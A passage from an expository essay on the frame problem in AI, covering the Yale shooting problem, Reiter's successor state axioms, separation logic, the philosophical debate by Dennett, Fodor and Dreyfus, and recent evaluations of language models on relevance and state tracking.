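|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended model | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded | Dead | The shot ends being alive |
| Unintended model | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded | Alive | The wait ends the gun's being loaded |

Every model must contain at least one abnormality. The gun is loaded after the first step. If it stays loaded during the wait, the shot kills the person, which is abnormal with respect to being alive. If it does not stay loaded, that is abnormal with respect to waiting. The two models in the table each have a different one of these abnormalities, so neither has fewer in the required sense. Circumscription therefore does not determine whether the person is alive or dead at the end.

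The unintended model comes from reasoning backward. If being alive is not abnormal with respect to the shot, then by axiom 3 the gun cannot have been loaded, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in two other non-monotonic logics, including Raymond Reiter's default logic.

Yoav Shoham and Vladimir Lifschitz had already proposed fixes that used the order of time. These selected models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, so the gun stays loaded and the abnormality occurs at the shot. Hanks and McDermott accepted that this gave the right answer here, but thought it undermined the purpose of circumscription. McCarthy had hoped for a general method that would minimize the right things in any problem, but with these fixes somebody had to know which conclusions were right and then choose a criterion that produced them. Hanks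 and McDermott also pointed out that after several years' wait it would be reasonable to doubt that the gun was still loaded.

### Causes and explanations

In 1987, Lifschitz and Brian Haugh each proposed a repair that minimized causes instead of abnormalities. The programmer states that loading causes the gun to be loaded and that shooting causes death, with a loaded gun as a precondition. A further axiom allows a fluent to change only if an action that causes the change succeeds. Circumscription then rules out any causes beyond those stated.

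This removes the trade-off between the two models. "Shooting causes death" is a general law that holds in every model, even one in which the gun is empty. The gun could become unloaded during the wait only if waiting caused unloading. A model with that extra cause is not minimal, because adding it doesn't remove any other cause. In the minimal model the gun therefore stays loaded and the person dies, as expected.

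Other researchers got the same result in ordinary logic. In 1987, Andrew Haas suggested writing formulas that list, for each kind of change, every action that could explain it. If a wall can change color only when somebody paints or wallpapers it, and nobody has done either, its color has not changed. Lenhart Schubert named these formulas explanation closure axioms and developed the idea in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*.

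Schubert's *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite* (1994) solves the Yale problem this way, with a turkey as the victim. In his version, a gun becomes unloaded only if Joe fires it, unloads it or spins the chamber. A separate axiom limits Joe's relevant actions to loading the gun between times 4 and 6 and firing it between times 10 and 12. The gun is therefore still loaded at time 10, and the turkey dies.

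The conclusion that the gun stayed loaded depends largely on the assumption that the list of actions is complete. Schubert thought this assumption belonged in the axioms rather than in the machinery of the logic. If the story included the sentence "Between loading and firing, another action either did or did not take place," readers would no longer feel sure that the gun stayed loaded, even though the sentence is a tautology. No reasonable logic could lose a conclusion because a tautology was added, so readers must have been relying on a convention that storytellers mention everything relevant. The odd sentence suggests that this storyteller might not have done so.

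### Reiter's solution

In 1991, Reiter combined explanation closure with the axioms for effects. His paper appeared in a volume in honor of McCarthy, under a title that promised "a simple solution (sometimes)". For each fluent, one collects all the ways an action can make it true and all the ways an action can make it false, and assumes that both lists are complete. The fluent then holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it held before and the action did not make it false:

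F(do(a, s)) ↔ (a makes F true in s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬(a makes F false in s))

This is a successor state axiom. In an example from Brachman and Levesque, an object is broken after an action if and only if it was fragile and the action was dropping it, the action was exploding a bomb near it, or it was already broken and the action was not repairing it. The axiom applies to every action a but names only those that can break or repair an object, so it implies that talking on the phone breaks nothing without mentioning phones.

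For the telephone call, suppose that a person can gain or lose an object only by picking it up or putting it down. Then:

has(p, x, do(a, s)) ↔ a = pickup(p, x) ∨ (has(p, x, s) ∧ a ≠ putdown(p, x))

Looking up a number and putting down a telephone are different actions, so if p had the telephone before the lookup, p still has it afterward. Under a similar axiom, q stops being at home only by going out, so q is still at home after the lookup. The proof that failed in 1969 now works, and the rule for lookups needs no extra clause about telephones.

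In the world with 20 actions and 50 fluents, Reiter's method needs 50 successor state axioms and 20 precondition axioms, which give the conditions under which each action is possible. That is 70 axioms, instead of up to 1,000 frame axioms plus the effect axioms. The method also needs axioms stating that differently named actions are different, one for each of the 190 pairs of actions, but these all have the same form and a program can generate them. The 70 axioms are also reasonably short, because the length of each successor state axiom grows only with the number of actions that affect its fluent.

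### What "sometimes" covers

Reiter's solution depends on knowing every way in which each fluent can change, which people often do not know. Schubert gives the example of a robot that goes to an object x and ends up next to it. Depending on its exact path, the robot may also end up next to other objects near x, so being next to something does not imply that the robot went to it. One can still say that the robot comes to be next to x only if it went to x or to something near x. This weaker axiom is enough to show that the robot's position did not change while it stood still, but it does not fit Reiter's "if and only if" form.

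The method also works only for actions with definite effects. Flipping a coin makes either heads or tails true, and Brachman and Levesque note that an axiom for this effect cannot take the required form. No action may make a fluent both true and false in the same situation. Their basic version also leaves out simultaneous actions and unobserved actions by other agents.

Indirect effects are harder to handle. If a brick moves, so does any brick on top of it, and it is more natural to state this once, as a general law about stacked bricks, than to repeat it in the description of every action that moves something. McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, extended the situation calculus approach to such laws, but only for theories of a restricted form.

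Defaults remained useful because of indirect effects. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, describes a program that checked whether the Space Shuttle could still maneuver in orbit when parts of its thruster system had failed. Flipping a switch directly changed only the switch's position, and everything else followed from rules about valves and wires. The programmers used a version of a default that Reiter had proposed in 1980, under which a fact stays true if assuming so is consistent. They wrote the program in a logic programming language whose rules run in only one direction. Such a program cannot reason backward from "still alive" to "the gun was not loaded", the step that produced the unintended model in the Yale problem.

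Reiter's solution does not solve the qualification problem. A precondition axiom gives the exact conditions under which an action is possible, so an axiom for dialing would have to cover all seven failures listed in the 1969 paper and any others. Schubert, who wanted to use ordinary logic wherever he could, conceded that this problem called for non-monotonic or probabilistic methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the narrower problem of stating what does not change as "more-or-less solved". That seems right, provided someone can list all the actions and fluents in advance.

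### The frame rule

Computer memory meets this condition unusually well, and the frame problem has a particularly neat solution there. Someone who proves that a procedure sorts one list correctly also wants to know that it leaves every other list alone. Around 2000, Peter O'Hearn, John Reynolds and others developed separation logic for proofs of this kind. Its frame rule takes its name from the frame problem:

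from {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

The first part means that if P is true before the program C runs, Q is true when it finishes. The star means that the two conditions describe separate parts of memory. So if C works correctly using only the memory that P describes, any fact R about the rest of memory stays true, as long as C does not assign to a variable that R mentions. For example, if a program changes the number in one memory cell from 1 to 2 and a different cell contains 7, the frame rule implies that the second cell still contains 7 afterward. The rule applies in the same way to a million other cells, without needing a separate axiom for each.

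Separation logic is close to the 1969 idea of grouping fluents in a frame, except that each proof divides memory as it needs to instead of using groups fixed in advance. Programmers now use separation logic in tools such as Infer, which Meta developed to find bugs in its code, and Iris, a system for computer-checked proofs about programs that run several tasks at once. Researchers have used Iris to prove safety properties of the programming language Rust.

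## The philosophers' frame problem and language models

Reiter's axioms work once somebody has listed the actions and the fluents, but people manage without such a list. Someone who takes a cup out of a cupboard knows at once that the cup has moved, and doesn't consider the temperature of the room or the date. The wider frame problem is how a mind limits its reasoning to what is relevant. Philosophers adapted it from McCarthy and Hayes's paper, keeping the name but changing the problem a good deal.

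The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Daniel Dennett with the first significant discussion of the frame problem by a philosopher, in 1978. Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can keep them "roughly faithful to the world" when it acts. He posed the question without mentioning logic or axioms, and it applies to any creature that acts on its beliefs.

### Three robots and a bomb

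Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* illustrates the problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon out will also bring out the bomb.

Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting. The bomb explodes when R1D1 has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the color of the walls and is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn. The next model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off while R2D1 sits outside the room, adding thousands of items to its list of things to ignore.

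R2D1 saves no work, because it has to derive and examine an implication before it can label it irrelevant. Dennett wanted a system that ignores most of what it knows without examining it. He cited Marvin Minsky's point that adding axioms about relevance to a logical system cannot achieve this, because the system still proves all the unwanted theorems and also proves that they are irrelevant.

More knowledge would not help either. Dennett imagined that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions. It believes with probability 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise, with probability 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and with probability 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It still has to find the belief about the bomb in time. The problem of induction asks what justifies our expectations about things we have not observed. Dennett denied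 that the frame problem is just this problem, because a robot could have all the right expectations and be unable to use them.

All three robots fail at what the 1969 paper calls the heuristic part of intelligence. R1 had the facts it needed, and a Missouri program with the same facts could have checked a proof that the bomb would come out with the wagon. McCarthy and Hayes deliberately left the heuristic part out of their paper, and with it much of what Dennett calls the frame problem.

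Dennett knew that he was stretching the term "frame problem." He borrowed Hayes's phrase "the whole pudding" for the broad problem and apologized to McCarthy and Hayes. In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), McCarthy agreed with most of Dennett's paper, but he wanted to keep "frame problem" for the narrow problem and liked Drew McDermott's term "prediction problem" for the broad one. He thought non-monotonic reasoning had essentially solved the narrow problem. The Yale shooting problem, which Hanks and McDermott presented the following year, showed that he was too optimistic.

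### Fodor's argument

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who had done much to develop the theory that thinking is computation, drew a more pessimistic conclusion. He used the frame problem in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) and an essay of 1987 to argue that computation could not explain how people form beliefs in general. One can set out the argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, in five steps:

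1. A robot that acts has to decide which of its beliefs to re-evaluate.
2. If it has as many beliefs as a person, it cannot check them all every time it moves.
3. It must therefore check only the relevant ones.
4. Any belief might turn out to be relevant. A belief about the plumber's visit matters to making tea if he has turned off the water.
5. The robot therefore cannot fix the set of beliefs to check in advance, and it has no evident way to find the right ones each time.

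Fodor compared the fourth step to science, where evidence from any field might bear on a theory. He thought perception was easier to explain because it draws on a limited store of information. For example, in a familiar visual illusion, two lines still look unequal after we measure them and find them equal. Fodor called general thinking "informationally unencapsulated", meaning it can draw on information from any source.

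Fodor asks how a mind works out that bananas and mandolins are relevant. A web search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" among billions, without reading them all again, but this doesn't answer his question because the user has already chosen the two words.

McDermott defended the strategy that most AI programs used, which he called the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program changes only the entries that an action affects, as STRIPS did. After taking a cup from the cupboard, a robot would update the location of the cup and the contents of the cupboard. If there was a spoon in the cup, its belief about the spoon's location would now be false. A programmer can add a rule about spoons, but the robot still cannot tell whether it has made all the necessary changes. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

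Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, quote Hayes's 1987 retort: "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas." Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, also called the philosophers' objections "merely superficially related" to the original problem, but he added that someone must answer them if we are to understand human thought as computation.

Lormand is right that a programmer can use Reiter's axioms without answering Fodor. The resemblance between the two problems is still more than superficial, because both come from the huge number of things that an action doesn't change. Reiter found a way to avoid writing all of these down, but a robot like Dennett's also needs a way to avoid thinking about them.

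### Fridgeons

The sleeping dog strategy relies on the assumption that most things stay the same when somebody acts. Fodor attacked this assumption by inventing the "fridgeon". A particle is a fridgeon exactly when Fodor's fridge is on. When he switches on the fridge, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, so an ordinary action changes a vast number of things.

Logic can handle this easily. One formula covers every particle:

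fridgeon(x, s) ↔ particle(x) ∧ on(fridge, s)

Fodor asked what justifies the assumption. Whether most things stay the same depends on which properties we count, and he wanted to know what entitles us to leave out fridgeons. Nelson Goodman had raised a similar difficulty about induction. He defined "grue" so that it applies to green things before a certain time and to blue things afterward. Every green emerald examined before that time is also grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green".

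Sperber and Wilson reply that people ignore fridgeons because nothing further follows from them. If we learn that some food has been in the fridge, we can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and those conclusions lead to others. This cannot be the whole answer, since astrology also supports plenty of inferences, so Sperber and Wilson add that minds evolved to favor roughly true theories, which give an organism some control over its surroundings.

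This explains well why nobody thinks about fridgeons and gives a programmer good reason to leave them out, but it does not show that our usual concepts divide up the world correctly. McCarthy and Hayes had tried to argue for something like that when they counted the ways of splitting an automaton into parts.

### How much evidence is enough

Fodor considered a mental process irrational if it reaches a conclusion without using all the relevant evidence available. Sperber and Wilson doubt that anyone meets this standard. Suppose you invite your grandmother to dinner and decide to cook osso buco, because she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant that specializes in it. You forget that she once said you couldn't find good veal any more. Your choice is still reasonable, although you didn't use all the relevant evidence in your memory.

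Their alternative is to weigh how much a piece of information helps you form or revise beliefs against the effort of processing it. The mind starts with what is easiest to notice or remember. This works better than chance because evolution and learning have made useful things easy to notice. For example, people pay more attention to objects coming toward them than to objects moving away, and more to their own children than to other people's. The mind then puts more effort into a line of thought while the benefits are growing, and less once they shrink. On this view, Hamlet should stop pursuing a line of thought when he expects another to be more useful.

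Fodor's general answer to proposals of this kind was that any shortcut limits the information a mind considers, and one must still explain how the mind sets that limit. Sperber and Wilson explain less well how a search begins than when it should stop, because their account needs the first thing that comes to mind to be fairly relevant already. For this they rely on memory keeping related information together, and they say they have no theory of memory of their own.

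Others have rejected Fodor's standard. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason*, a thesis from the University of Maryland, argues that he relied on a norm of rationality that nobody can satisfy. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work*, objected that Fodor had confused everyday common sense with what the scientific community has achieved over millennia. These objections weaken Fodor's argument considerably, because a theory of mind does not have to explain a feat that no individual performs, though it must still explain why people so often think of what is relevant, such as the plumber when they want tea.

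### The regress of contexts

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticized AI since the 1960s, arrived at a similar problem in a different way. Dennett noted that Dreyfus's 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* never explicitly mentions the frame problem, although many of its complaints are close to it. Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* recounts Dreyfus's example of betting on a racehorse. A person normally considers factors such as the horse's age and past wins, but a sensible bet also depends on the particular situation.

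A program with rules about which facts matter in which context would still have to recognize the context before it could apply them. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, for example, the relevant result is that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or reach the surface under the cup if it is cleaning the cupboard. The robot can recognize the context only from features of the situation, and which features are significant depends on a broader context, which it must also recognize. Dreyfus called this "a regress of contexts".

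In the 1970s, Minsky and Roger Schank tried to deal with context by giving programs stereotypes of common situations. Minsky happened to call his "frames". Each stereotype specified what the program should look for and what it could assume. Dennett thought this worked well as long as events fit the stereotype. When something unusual happened, the program could not recover from its error, and a designer had to add a provision for that case.

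Dreyfus thought that people escape the regress through background familiarity with how things behave, acquired from experience. He admired the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's theory that past experience shapes the patterns of activity into which a brain settles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes Dreyfus for not explaining how familiarity picks out what is relevant. He did suggest where to look for an explanation, and his suggestion resembles a trained neural network more than a set of axioms.

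Dreyfus also distinguished solving the problem from avoiding it. In the 1980s and 1990s, Rodney Brooks built robots that reacted to their surroundings without consulting a detailed model of the world. Dreyfus said the robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they responded only to fixed features of the environment. A chess program also avoids the problem, since the rules determine in advance what can matter. To solve it, a system would have to reliably pick out what matters in situations nobody had specified beforehand.

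Explaining how a system does this is another task. Dennett called a design a "cognitive wheel" if it works but is very different from anything in biology. Wheels work well for getting around, but no large animal has them. He suspected that all the proposals of the time for solving the frame problem, including circumscription, were cognitive wheels. We could build a robot that uses one to make a sandwich and learn nothing about how people do it.

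### What the 1969 paper said about learning

McCarthy and Hayes considered some ways of building an intelligent machine without writing down what it should know. One, based on a proposal by several researchers, treated intelligence as the ability to predict how a sequence will continue. McCarthy and Hayes agreed that a person's experience could in principle be treated as a sequence of events, but thought it hopeless to represent what people know in that form. Someone who correctly predicts the course of a football game predicts that one team is getting tired and should start to fumble, without predicting every movement of the players or the play of light and shadow. A machine that predicted experience would first have to encode it in a suitable form, and they thought this encoding was harder than anything the sequence researchers were attempting.

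Today's language models are first trained to predict the next piece of a text. They largely escape the objection because people have already encoded events in words. A written report of a football game mentions that the team is tired and leaves out most of the light and shadow. A model also assigns probabilities to many possible continuations, so it doesn't have to predict the exact words. The objection was sound against the simple experiments of the 1960s, but McCarthy and Hayes did not foresee how much a machine could learn from predicting text.

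McCarthy and Hayes also discussed evolving programs. Lawrence Fogel had evolved automata with fewer than 10 states to predict simple sequences, and they doubted that the method would work beyond about 100 states. Richard Friedberg had mutated computer programs at random. McCarthy and Hayes objected that a small change in behavior, such as the effect of learning one fact, often does not correspond to a small change in a program's code. Training a neural network largely avoids this difficulty, because each step makes small adjustments to a huge number of weights in directions that reduce the error.

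McCarthy and Hayes allowed that simulated natural selection might eventually produce intelligence, but they expected, wrongly, to succeed sooner by understanding what intelligence is. They also wrote that simulating natural selection "would seem to be a dangerous procedure", because designers who did not understand how the resulting program's intelligence worked might lose control of it. Their warning also applies to modern training, though it is not natural selection, because nobody designs the reasoning that a trained network ends up using.

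In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues suggested that unwanted side effects are related to the frame problem. A robot whose only goal is to move a box has no reason to avoid knocking over a vase, and its designer cannot list everything it should leave alone. Researchers later proposed penalties for unnecessary changes, but they must decide which changes count. A robot that turns on Jerry Fodor's refrigerator, for example, should not be penalized for making every particle in the universe a "fridgeon", his term for any particle that exists while his refrigerator is on.

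### Tests on language models

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested the wider problem with a question about directions. The model plays a guide in a city and receives ten facts, including that a car has broken down, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, the trains are late, and mimosas are in bloom in a park. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model must say which facts affect the route and which it can ignore. The same prompt then adds that a path near the café is closed and that the visitor wants to take a train to a museum afterward, so the late trains now matter.

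Oka gave 13 models the prompt five times each, without examples. GPT-4o scored the answers out of 60 on criteria such as selecting relevant information and adapting to the changes. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The best small open model, Microsoft's Phi-3, averaged 28.0, and the weakest scored 0.

These scores show that the larger models gave more sensible answers, but little else. GPT-4o was one of the models tested and also did all the scoring, and no person checked its scores. The prompt includes no map, so there is no correct route. The prompt also makes the task much easier than the one Dennett's robots faced, because it lists ten facts and tells the model to decide which of them matter, whereas R1 had to realize without prompting that it should think about the bomb.

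Wu and Liu (2025) tested whether language models can keep track of what actions change and what they leave unchanged, which is closer to the original problem. Their questions were about toy worlds of blocks, crates and trucks. In their method, ProRAC, a model first extracts the initial state, the actions and the question from a story. It then takes the actions one at a time, much as one applies the result function in the situation calculus, checking that each action is possible and writing out the complete new state. Finally, it compares the question with the final state. A person supplies the preconditions and effects of each action in English.

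Wu and Liu tried this with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. On block-stacking problems with at most five actions, all three got every answer right. On a harder benchmark with up to 19 actions, ProRAC usually helped the two larger models, but there were exceptions. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

| Toy world and task | Model | Asked directly | With ProRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
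| Depots, full state after the actions | GPT-4o | 73.7 | 94.7 |
| Mystery, effects of an action | DeepSeek-V3 | 52.2 | 100 |
| Visitall, full state after the actions | GPT-4o | 80.0 | 53.3 |
| Grippers, effects of an action | GPT-4o-mini | 84.6 | 59.6 |

Wu and Liu suspect that the Visitall problems were hard because the descriptions list every connection between places, which makes the relevant facts difficult for a model to find. They also found and corrected wrong answers in the benchmark's answer key, but they could not check every question, so small differences between scores mean little.

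Sometimes a model changed the recorded state of an object that the action did not affect. Sometimes it moved a block to the table but did not record that the block underneath was now clear. And sometimes it added an extra precondition and declared a possible action impossible. Wu and Liu connect these mistakes, respectively, to the frame problem, the problem of indirect effects and the qualification problem. The last connection is loose, because the qualification problem concerns conditions that nobody has listed, and here the instructions listed every condition.

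A program based on successor state axioms would make none of these mistakes once somebody had formalized the toy world correctly. But it could not answer Oka's question about the library until somebody had written axioms for cafés, collapsing buildings and mimosas. Language models, by contrast, can usually tell that the flowers don't matter, but the ones that Wu and Liu tested could lose track of a crate.

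Both studies used models that are now well over a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Coding agents built on newer models complete jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day. Without being given a list of ten facts, they have to decide which of thousands of files to read and what else a change might break. That is much closer to the wider frame problem, and they often succeed, though they make mistakes, as people do. Dennett thought people make up for sloppy planning by checking their progress often, and coding agents do the same when they run tests as they work.

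Miracchi (2020) argued in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research* that computation could not reproduce this kind of flexibility except in very restricted settings, because computers respond only to the form of symbols, while people respond to their meaning. One of her examples is the rule that you should bring a gift when a colleague invites you to dinner. The invitation can come in any wording, and wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child will all do. Language models handle that variety easily, which counts against her prediction. But good performance alone does not show that they have the sensitivity to meaning that she attributes to people.

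Researchers only partly understand how language models find what is relevant. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer compares every piece of the text with all the pieces before it and gives each a weight. The model therefore considers everything in the text it has been given, which Fodor's second step rules out. This is possible because modern chips make enormous numbers of comparisons at once. Dennett had dismissed most hopes for parallel computers as hand-waving, and McCarthy doubted that such machines would generate new ideas by themselves. But these comparisons cover only the text the model is given. What it learned in training is spread across its parameters, and researchers can only partly trace how one fact among millions comes to influence a particular answer.
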